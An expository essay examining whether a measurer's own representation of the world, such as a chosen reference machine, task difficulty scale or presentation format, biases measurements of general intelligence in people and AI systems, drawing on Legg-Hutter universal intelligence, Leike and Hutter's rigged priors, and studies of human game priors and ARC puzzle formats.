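# Does a Measurer's Own Way of Representing the World Bias Its Measurement of General Intelligence?

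## What is measured and what the measurer brings

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including tasks the system was not prepared for. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and researchers now also try to measure it in animals and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Every measurement involves a system that attempts the tasks and a measurer who chooses the tasks, reads the answers and assigns a score. The measurer describes the world in their own concepts, which may or may not resemble the system's. The question is whether the resemblance changes the score, and in which direction.

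Two people can disagree about how general a program is because one knows more about how it works. In 2003 the computer scientists Sanghi and Dowe wrote a short Perl program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. Someone who sees only its answers might conclude that it is fairly general, because it copes with many kinds of puzzle. A colleague who has read the code might call it narrow, having found nothing in its routines that would help outside the tests. Dowe's own view is close to the colleague's. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) cite the program as evidence that a system without intelligence can do well on IQ tests.

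Two people who see the same program give the same answers can disagree about its intelligence if only one of them has read the code. Alan Turing remarked in 1948 that a judgement of intelligence depends on the observer as well as on the object. But the disagreement alone does not settle who is right. Reading the code is a good way to find out where a program will fail, but it can also make a real achievement look like a trick.

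### Terms

The measurer is the person, group, standard test or other AI system that assigns an intelligence score, and the measured agent is the system being scored. A representation is the stock of concepts, encodings and routines that a system uses to describe situations and find actions. For example, an experienced chess player has a representation that lets them see a pinned knight where a beginner sees only pieces on squares. Two players who share this representation can describe each other's games in a few words, while the beginner would have to list the moves one by one.

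Familiarity is how strongly the measurer expects a behaviour, and recognition is identifying the algorithm that produces it. A measurer can have either without the other. A grandmaster may expect a chess engine's move without knowing how the engine chose it, while the engine's programmer may know the search procedure line by line and still be surprised by the move.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses "familiar" in a different sense. A "familiar intelligence" has the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, while a "strange intelligence" combines superhuman performance with errors that few humans would make. A system can be strange in this sense even if the measurer knows its algorithm completely.

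### Capability and generality

A single score for general intelligence usually mixes how well an agent performs with how evenly it performs across tasks. Spearman's g, the best-known statistic in the field, is the factor behind the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. It describes how scores vary across a population, so it does not separate level from evenness for an individual or measure how general one person or program is.

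In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and a different group of colleagues proposed a metric that does. It starts from a difficulty scale. For each difficulty h, let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at that level that the agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity, H, is the average difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves:

H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh

If an agent solves everything up to some limit and nothing above it, H is exactly half of Ψ. Success on harder tasks combined with failure on easier ones pushes H above that half. The metric turns the excess into a spread, S, and defines generality, Γ, as its reciprocal:

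S = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)), Γ = 1/S

If each difficulty level has the same number of tasks, three very different systems can solve equally many. A generalist solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above. A specialist solves half the tasks at every level up to 10, perhaps because it can handle one subject but not another. A third system fails every task up to difficulty 5 and solves every task above that, up to 10.

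| System | Capability Ψ | Average difficulty solved H | Spread S | Generality Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Specialist | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Upside-down system | 5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

Capability and generality also diverge in real systems. The 2021 study compared 48 people with 12 artificial systems on finding the missing letter in a series. Two programs that rely on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed a progression and missed easy series that followed another pattern. The colleague who has read the Perl code suspects that the program has a similar profile over a wider range of tasks.

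The metric needs a difficulty scale, which someone has to supply. For the letter series, the group used Levin's Kt, which combines the length of a program that generates the series with the program's running time. Other tasks allow several reasonable scales, and the choice can change the ranking. The group also used two scales to analyse the same answers from 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. On the first scale, a flower is hard if many of its ten nearest neighbours in the data belong to another species. A neural network then has the highest capability and a kind of decision tree the highest generality. On the second scale, a flower is hard if a decision tree needs many steps to classify it. A linear discriminant then has the highest capability and a support vector machine the highest generality.

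Measuring a task's difficulty by human effort is tempting but risky. According to *general intelligence*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, calculus is objectively much easier than walking, although people learn to walk more easily. A measurer who grades tasks by human effort would therefore rank walking near the bottom and calculus near the top. A computer algebra program would then seem extremely ungeneral, because it fails the easy task and passes the hard one. If the measurer swapped the two tasks, the same program would seem modestly general.

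The scale therefore still depends on the measurer's choice, which is now built into the formula. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that its authors have no way to quantify challenges and environments so as to define "more general" formally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one unified property for such a scale to measure.

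### When a difference between measurers is a bias

Suppose two measurers score the same agent, and one gives it 60 points while the other gives it 80. The score therefore depends on the measurer, since the agent is the same. We still don't know whether 60 is too low, 80 is too high, or both are wrong.

Showing that a measurement is biased requires a reference value to compare it with. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the part of an error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, and bias as an estimate of that systematic error. Under its definitions, the reference value can be a true value, the value of a measurement standard with negligible uncertainty, or a conventional value.

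For general intelligence, convention is the realistic option, because nobody knows a system's true generality and there is no reference test to check measurements against, as a standard weight checks a kitchen scale. Measurers can still agree beforehand on a set of tasks, a difficulty scale and a way of counting success. For the Perl program, they might agree on a varied set of new tasks unlike those in IQ tests. The person with the answer sheets would predict a fair rate of success, and the colleague with the code would predict a low one. The result would show who was wrong in this case, and repeating the trial with many other programs would show whether the error was systematic.

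In *Bias* (2022), Thomas Kelly similarly explains bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects with the case of a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often for both teams. The referee errs systematically, yet most people would sooner call him incompetent than biased. Likewise, a measurer who takes ten points off every agent's score has a bias in JCGM's sense but doesn't change the ranking. The bias that matters for shared representations is one whose size or direction depends on whether the agent shares the measurer's way of describing the world.

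Scores can also depend on the measurer when nobody has made a mistake. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) illustrates this with a coin toss. Tessa tosses the coin and Obi calls it to decide who goes first in a game. The toss is random enough if Obi has only his eyesight, but not if he has sensors that record the start of the toss and a computer that works out the landing in a millisecond. The coin is the same in both cases, and Obi was right that he couldn't predict the toss by eye.

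They apply the idea to AI models as follows. An evaluator e puts questions to a black box and then accepts or rejects it. The box contains either the model g or a source μ of acceptable answers, which stands for the real capability. The evaluator's power to tell them apart is

dist = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|

If this number is at most a small threshold ε, the evaluator cannot distinguish the model from the capability at that threshold. A claim that the model is intelligent then has meaning only relative to a stated class of evaluators. This is a clear case for saying that the measurement depends on the measurer, but the definition does not imply that an evaluator who shares the model's concepts will score it higher or lower than one who does not.

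People arguing publicly about AI often allege bias before they have agreed on a standard. In 2026 the philosopher David Danks and his co-authors argued that artificial general intelligence has already arrived by reasonable standards, provided that the people judging it avoid anthropocentric biases. Patrick Lin replied in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that the argument seemed to depend crucially on behaviourism, the view that behaviour settles such questions. Until the two sides agree on a standard, a charge of bias from either one assumes the point in dispute.

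### How sharing could move the score

Different authors, writing for different purposes, have described three effects. When the measurer and the agent share a way of representing the world, the measurer may discount the agent's success. The agent may also gain an advantage because the test or the judge uses its language. If they don't share a way of representing the world, the measurer may miss an ability entirely.

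*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what appears "(to observers) to be an immense search space". An observer who already knows a shortcut sees a much smaller space, and so gives the same feat less credit. Yudkowsky's own measure, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, likewise scores success by how improbable the outcome would have been without optimization, relative to some prior expectation.

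A reader named Toby tested this approach with two problems. In the first, a system must output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ, which means all ones or all zeros. In the second, the ten million bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings solve the first problem, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits of improbability. Far more strings solve the second, so a solution scores fewer bits, yet the music problem seems to demand much more intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that the first problem looks trivial because the judge sees the short solution at once and invents the program without noticing the work involved. A mind that missed the pattern, and could only submit strings to a tester whose workings it could not see, would find the problem very hard. If that mind also found it easy to sing music files, it might be more impressed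 by the string of identical bits.

The exchange explains how a shared routine could lower a score, but it relies on an imagined case, and knowledge of the mechanism can also raise a score. The Arbital article gives the example of an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain and sees captaining a ship and forging iron as separate talents. Someone who knows what the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum may contribute to both sees common mental work, and so has reason to rate human generality higher. According to the article, people underestimate their own generality partly because they stop noticing what all humans share.

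A test's language can favour some test-takers before anyone judges an answer. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, points out that a test written in English would disadvantage any AI system without extensive training on text and any person who knows no English. Two agents equally able to solve new problems could then score differently because only one can read the questions. A human or automated judge can add to the advantage by following an answer more easily when it is in a form the judge already uses.

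Medicine offers the clearest examples of hidden ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recall the case of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. The people around her believed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Her intelligence had not changed, but she and her observers now had a code in common.

Hidden ability and a language advantage can look alike, since both leave an agent without the shared language scoring below one that has it. Testing each agent on the same problems in another form distinguishes them. If the agent that reads English does worse when the problems come without words, the English test inflated its score. If the other agent does better when the problems come in a form it can use, the English test understated its ability. Both errors may occur in the same comparison.

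*Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) argues more generally that a measurer must be cognitively very close to an agent to rank it both accurately and efficiently. Without that closeness, the measurer could in principle sample the agent's whole sensory environment and all its responses afresh, but this would be slow. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) adds that accuracy and confidence fall progressively as measurer and agent diverge. These are results within a theoretical framework, and they concern reliability. A less reliable score may be too high as easily as too low, so a further argument is needed to show that distance hides ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel supply part of that argument. An AI system with a strange profile will sometimes fail at tasks that people find obvious, and a measurer who treats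 such failures as decisive will underrate it.

These effects can act on the same score in opposite directions. Suppose an agent would score 50 points by the agreed standard. A test in the agent's own format adds 15 points, and a judge who knows the agent's method subtracts 15. The reported score is still 50, even though it contains two 15-point errors. To find them, an experimenter has to change the judge's knowledge and the test's format one at a time.

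## Choosing which environments count

A measurer who picks test tasks from experience will probably pick ones that are easy to describe in their own concepts. They could avoid this by including every task that a computer can run. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a measure that does so. But the measurer still has to decide how much each task counts, and under this definition that depends on the programming language they use to describe the tasks.

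### The measure term by term

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent interacts with an environment by choosing actions, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a player who keeps track of the results will eventually find a better guess. The same format fits a game of chess or a logic puzzle.

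V is the total reward an agent can expect in an environment. The measure covers every environment that a computer can simulate, including those with chance events, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. V therefore lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. They point out that intelligence tests already reward people for preferring simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer only because the rule behind it is simpler than others that fit. For example, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58.

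They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas the record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will print it. The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

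A program has a length only in some particular language. The reference machine is the computer whose language the measurer uses for this purpose. It must be universal, which means that it can run any program written for any other computer once it has a suitable translator. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The reference machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another, and this keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

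IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low by this formula. It excels in one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and misses even trivial patterns elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it gains a little in many simple environments.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with a prior, a set of initial beliefs about which environment it is in, which uses the same weights 2^(−K(μ)). It rules out environments that conflict with what it has observed, then takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate K in every case, but it serves as an ideal for comparison.

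### Why the measure looked objective

Legg and Hutter wrote that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They argued that every model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, which suggests that computation is a fundamental property rather than the product of a culture or species. By "objective" they meant that the score doesn't rest on the opinions of human judges, which is true once someone has fixed the reference machine. But they also conceded that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, and that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one.

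They thought the concession was small because of the invariance theorem. Suppose the shortest program for some environment takes 100 bits on one machine, and a second machine can run any program for the first after reading a 20-bit translator. The environment's complexity on the second machine is then at most 120 bits. For every other environment, however complex, the increase is also at most 20 bits. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that the field usually treats the choice of machine as largely insignificant because the theorems hold for all of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that universal machines are not unique but assumes a canonical one.

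This is reasonable when the objects are long, because 20 bits make no practical difference to the complexity of a file of eight million bits. But the intelligence measure uses weights that are powers of two, so a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Suppose a million coin tosses produce a string s. On an ordinary machine, a random program prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print s if its input is 0, and treat anything after an initial 1 as a program for the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but a random program on it prints s more than half the time.

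Much smaller shifts can reorder agents. Suppose a measure has only two environments, one built around lists and the other around logical rules. Agent A scores 0.9 in the list environment and 0.3 in the rule environment, and agent B the reverse. On a machine whose language handles lists well, the list environment takes 10 bits to describe and the rule environment takes 13, so the list environment has eight times the weight. A's weighted average is then 0.83 and B's is 0.37. On a machine whose language suits rules, the two lengths swap, so changing each description by three bits reverses the ranking. The full measure has infinitely many environments, and some of these effects may cancel out, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

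### Machines rigged against an agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied how badly the choice of machine could affect AIXI. If the task is only to predict a sequence of bits, a poor choice adds at most a fixed number of errors, which hardly matter when the sequence is long. A poor choice can do more harm to an agent that acts, because a single bad action may close off everything that would have followed. The agent may also never find out that its initial beliefs were wrong, because those beliefs keep it from trying the alternative.

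Leike and Hutter's first construction, the indifference prior, makes all behaviour equally good. Suppose only an agent's first m steps count towards its score, and it has two possible actions, 0 and 1. On the new machine, every program begins with m extra bits, each of which determines whether the agent's action at one step gets flipped. All patterns of flips have the same weight. So whatever the agent does, every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the original environment, and the agent gets the score it would have got by tossing coins. AIXI still has the highest score, but every other agent has the same score. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than m bits. If more steps count and the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

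The dogmatic prior is more damaging. Leike and Hutter construct one for any policy that a computer can follow. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, such as always pulling the left lever of a slot machine with several levers. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it, an outcome they call hell. Under the dogmatic prior, an agent that has followed the policy so far assigns a probability of 1/(1 + ε) to deviation leading to hell, where ε is any small positive number.

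With ε = 0.01 the probability is about 99%. The agent can then expect at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Following the policy gives it no evidence about the threat, because the normal and threatening environments look identical unless it deviates. AIXI could stay at one lever indefinitely as long as that lever gives some reward. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

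Three corollaries extend this to intelligence scores. Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and builds AIXI on a different machine. For some such machine, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the lowest score any agent can get. Corollary 14 keeps AIXI fixed and changes the machine behind the measure so that AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. By Corollary 15, any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the top on some measure.

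Corollary 14 is easy to work through with ε = 0.01. AIXI, built on an ordinary machine, makes some first move. Call it "left". Define a trap environment in which going left leads to zero reward for ever and any other first move leads to the maximum reward for ever. The new measure gives the trap a weight of 0.99 and keeps the old measure with a weight of 0.01. The scores are

AIXI: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (its old score) ≤ 0.01

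An agent that starts by going right: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (its old score) ≥ 0.99

The second agent can go right once and then sit still, and it will still outscore AIXI by at least 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. If left and right are the only moves, an agent that tosses a coin for its first move scores about 0.5. AIXI behaves as it did under the old measure, which still ranks it first.

### When the agent and the measure share a machine

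AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if its prior and the measure use the same reference machine. The measure's machine is the measurer's way of representing the possible tasks, and AIXI's machine is the agent's. When the two are the same, AIXI's initial beliefs about which task it faces exactly match the weights the measure gives those tasks. Sharing a representation therefore raises AIXI's score, in some cases from almost the lowest possible to the highest.

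Other agents can score well without sharing the measurer's representation. The agent that goes right and then sits still has no representation of the tasks, but it scores 0.99 because this behavior happens to suit the trap. A high score from an unknown machine may therefore reflect a shared representation, broad ability or a lucky fit with the tasks.

The theorems prove that AIXI's score depends on the measurer, but not that the rigged measure is biased, since they give no reason to treat the ordinary machine as the standard. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the mismatch to an agent engaged in one reality while another determines whether it succeeds.

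### The search for a natural machine

No sensible measurer would choose the machine with the trap in it. If some machines are natural and others contrived, a measurer could use only the natural ones, but that requires a definition of "natural".

Müller tried to measure how natural a universal machine is by asking how easily machines can imitate each other. The contrived machine in his coin-toss example can imitate the ordinary one after reading one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the contrived one. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines, in which each machine is fed random bits and the walk moves to whichever machine it starts to imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, it would spend more time at machines that are easy to imitate, and the share of time spent at each machine would measure how natural it is.

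The walk does not settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines in which the first passes to the second with probability at least 1/2, the second to the third with at least 3/4, the third to the fourth with at least 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities stays above 0.28, so a walk that enters the chain has more than a one-in-four chance of following it forever and never returning to where it began.

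Some smaller sets of machines do have a stable pattern. But applying the same code to the outputs of every machine in such a set produces another set with an equally good claim to be natural. Müller compares this to renaming the objects that the strings describe. Someone recording the state of a gas could list the positions of the particles first or their velocities first, and the two records may differ in complexity although the gas is the same. He concludes that this ambiguity will affect any attempt to remove machine-dependence. Anyone measuring intelligence therefore always has to choose an encoding, even if everyone agrees on the tasks.

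Averaging over all the machines doesn't help either, because the measurer must then choose the weights instead of a machine. Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted average of the priors of all universal machines is itself the prior of some universal machine. Conversely, the prior of any universal machine, including a rigged one, can be obtained by adjusting the weights.

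Young also shows how data can make the choice matter less. Suppose the true source of some sequences starts with a weight of 1/1,024 in the average. The total extra prediction error, compared with knowing the source from the start, is then less than 10 bits, which over 1,000 sequences is less than a hundredth of a bit each. But this result concerns prediction, where a wrong guess adds a little error and doesn't stop the next sequence from arriving, so it doesn't protect an agent that has already entered a state it can't escape.

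### Staying close to an agreed machine

A more modest proposal is to accept a new machine only if it is close to a familiar one, meaning that each can run the other's programs with a short translator. This should limit how much a measurer can favour strange environments. Leike and Hutter calculated the lengths of the translators for their own constructions. Running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes a translator of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01.

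The trap from Corollary 14 shows how little that is. Suppose a machine reads the first seven bits of its input. If all seven are 0, it runs the rest as a program for the ordinary machine. Otherwise, it runs the trap. Of the 128 possible openings, 127 lead to the trap, so the trap has a weight of just over 0.99. A rule that allowed translators of up to ten bits in this direction would permit this machine.

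A limit in the opposite direction is stricter. To imitate a dogmatic machine, the original machine needs a description of the protected policy, so a tight limit would exclude dogmas that take many bits to state. It might not exclude a simple dogma such as "do nothing". The trap is hardly more complicated, since it requires only the name of a single move and some fixed overhead. Whatever the limit, someone must first choose the machine from which to measure the distance, and Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the requirement only pushes the choice back to that machine.

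*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes another attempt to improve on a first choice, a proposal by Peter Sunehag and Hutter to start from one reference machine and construct better ones by making highly useful programs short. This could bring the weights closer to what matters in practice. But usefulness depends on the measurer's goals, so those goals would affect the score along with the measurer's language.

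A measurer could also openly treat the machine as a convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people converge on because it stands out. People could still write programs in their preferred language if they added an interpreter for it and counted that interpreter as part of what they already know. The proposal concerns inductive inference, but something similar would work for intelligence scores. Two measurers who used the same machine and declared their interpreters could tell how far their starting points differed, though the agreed machine might still favour some agents.

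### Doing without the weights

Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. Without Occam's razor, the measurer needs another way to combine infinitely many results, and cannot give them all equal weight. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter say that no-free-lunch theorems, which assume equal weights, do not apply to their measure.

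Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposes comparing two agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. Winning by 10,000 counts no more than winning by 0.00001. Because there are infinitely many voters, one can't simply count the votes, so a mathematical object called an ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. For every set, either that set or its complement is large enough.

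The method replaces numerical weights with the choice of an ultrafilter, which is at least as drastic. If the environments are split into those whose first observation is an even number and those whose first observation is odd, one group must count as the winner under the ultrafilter. Two agents can then be combined into a team that behaves like the first agent when the first observation is even and like the second when it is odd. Alexander proves that the team always counts as exactly as intelligent as one of its members. If the even group wins, the second agent's contribution doesn't affect the result, however good it is. The useful kind of ultrafilter, in which no single environment decides everything, is also impossible to write down explicitly. Alexander describes the choice of ultrafilter as a catch-all for hidden parameters such as how much risk one is willing to accept.

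Bennett attributes the problem to treating the mind as separate from the world. In AIXI, the mind is a program f₁, an interpreter f₂ runs it, and the result acts on the reality f₃. Success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so nobody can evaluate the mind apart from its interpreter. Bennett instead treats the agent as part of the reality in which it acts, with the universe as the only interpreter. A model of a task is then a set of rules built from the agent's own physical machinery. The model's "weakness" indicates how many tasks an agent could complete with it. Bennett proves that, within this framework, choosing the weakest model that fits the examples is optimal. In his experiments, weakness was a better guide than description length to which model would generalise.

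He calls weakness objective because no interpreter stands between the agent and reality. For a single agent, this removes the arbitrary reference machine. Comparing two agents with different machinery is harder, because each has its own stock of rules and so its own list of possible tasks. Someone would have to decide which tasks on one list correspond to which on the other, and whether each should count equally. Those decisions would again depend on the measurer's own way of dividing the world into tasks.

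Sequence problems allow a simpler precaution. Legg and Hutter discuss the C-test, an earlier test made up of letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. Its designers kept only series for which one explanation is much simpler than any alternative. If the gap is wide enough, a modest change of machine may alter the measured complexities but won't change which answer is correct. The resulting test is narrower, because it leaves out ambiguous problems and interactive environments in which an agent must explore.

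### Results with an ordinary machine

The theorems above all concern what is possible. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested what happens with an ordinary machine. They could not calculate K, so they generated random programs and used each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling automatically gives them more weight. The programs were in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols. They discarded programs that ran for too long.

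Legg and Veness tested six agents. The simplest acted at random, and another tracked only the average reward of each action. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of an action in a given situation. The last, MC-AIXI, was a practical approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, with the random agent scoring zero and MC-AIXI scoring highest.

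They then tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols on the machine's tape instead of 5, used more cells for each observation, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the limit on computing time. The results were qualitatively the same each time. Trial length affected the ranking more clearly. In shorter trials the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn.

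This is encouraging, but the modified machines were all close relatives of BF. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They did not test either, and they describe their result as a single data point. They also did not build any of the agents around BF the way AIXI's prior is built around its reference machine. The experiment therefore indicates that small changes to the machine do not change the ranking of these agents, but it does not measure how much an agent would gain from sharing the measurer's machine.

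One detail of their design weakens the trap from Corollary 14. The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, and both versions are equally likely. Every trap that punishes going left is therefore matched by a version that rewards it just as much. An agent that must make its first move without any information about which version it faces gains nothing on average from either choice. This rules out the simplest form of rigging, but more elaborate traps could survive, such as one that reveals the sign first and takes effect later.

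The worst cases also differ from an ordinary choice of language because they target a particular agent. Whoever builds the trap must know AIXI's first move beforehand and put 99% of the weight on one environment designed to punish it. A measurer who adopts a simple language before seeing any agent can't do this. Practice would also help, and Leike and Hutter's theorems are about agents that get none. Legg and Veness expect very powerful agents to score well on any machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. An agent that had fallen into the trap during practice, and could then start again, would have good evidence against going left.

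The theorems prove that no general guarantee protects the scores from a bad choice of machine, but they don't establish how often a choice is bad. Even the claim that most machines are harmless requires some way of weighting the machines, and Müller looked for one but could not find it.

A smaller, less noticeable bias is more likely, because the people who choose a reference machine often have the same training and use the same programming languages as the people who design the agents. If both groups find lists natural, list environments will get short programs and the agents will be good at lists. Those agents will then have an advantage over agents with a different background, without anyone rigging the measure. In the two-environment example, three bits were enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would have only a minor effect for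 highly intelligent agents. Checking this would require running the same agents on machines with substantially different structures, which Legg and Veness left for later work.

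## Presenting the tasks in a form the system can use

Two measurers can agree on every task and every weight and still give the same system different scores if they present the tasks in different forms. A chess problem can appear as a diagram, a list of pieces and squares, or a string of numbers. Each version contains the same information, but most people would struggle with the numbers, while a program may accept only numbers. A measurer will probably choose a form that seems clear to them, which helps any system that works well with that form.

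### A game with its pictures changed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much human players rely on a game's pictures. They built a browser game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. The researchers then changed how the game looked but kept the layout, the rules and the shortest solution. For each version they recruited 120 people, none of whom had played another version.

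| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
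| The same, with a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| No visual cues about objects, their meaning, use or similarity | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so players had been using the pictures to guess the goal. Disrupting other habits, by rotating the screen 90 degrees or reversing the arrow keys, raised the average time to about 3 minutes. Without any of the visual cues, players explored almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

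To test whether the altered games were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program that started with no knowledge of keys or ladders. It played a smaller version of the game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the objects, their meanings or their uses made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional neural network, a design that treats similar patches of an image in similar ways. So the program had an assumption about the world built into it, even though it had supposedly started from nothing.

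The pictures also changed how far people were ahead of the program. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with altered ones, while the program needed about 4 million in both cases. The human lead therefore fell from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600, although the rules were the same. People were still far ahead, but a measurer who used only the ordinary version would have mistaken knowledge about princesses and fire for faster learning. That knowledge should count if the agreed standard is how well a system will cope in a world that people designed, but not if it is how quickly the system learns something new.

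Familiar pictures can also lower a score. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### The same puzzles as text, pictures and words

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to deal with prior knowledge by stating in advance which knowledge his test assumes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a fair comparison between people and AI systems puts requirements on the prior knowledge of both. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver studies a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only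 "core knowledge", such as knowledge of objects, small numbers and basic geometry.

Declaring the knowledge doesn't determine the tasks' format. People see ARC grids as pictures, while language models usually get rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. The digits make it hard to see shapes that a person would notice immediately in a picture, but they give the exact content of every cell. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that replacing the digits with pictures lowers models' scores. In pictures of 20-by-20 grids, models often confuse a cell with its neighbours.

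*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles. Each puzzle is about one simple concept, such as inside and outside. The researchers gave them to three AI models and compared the models with people who had seen the puzzles as pictures in an earlier study. In some trials the models could write and run Python programs.

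| Solver | Text (% correct) | Picture (% correct) | Picture with Python (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | no data | 73.0 | no data |

A measurer who presented the tasks as text would find o3 slightly ahead of people, while one who presented them as pictures would find people 13 times as successful as o3.

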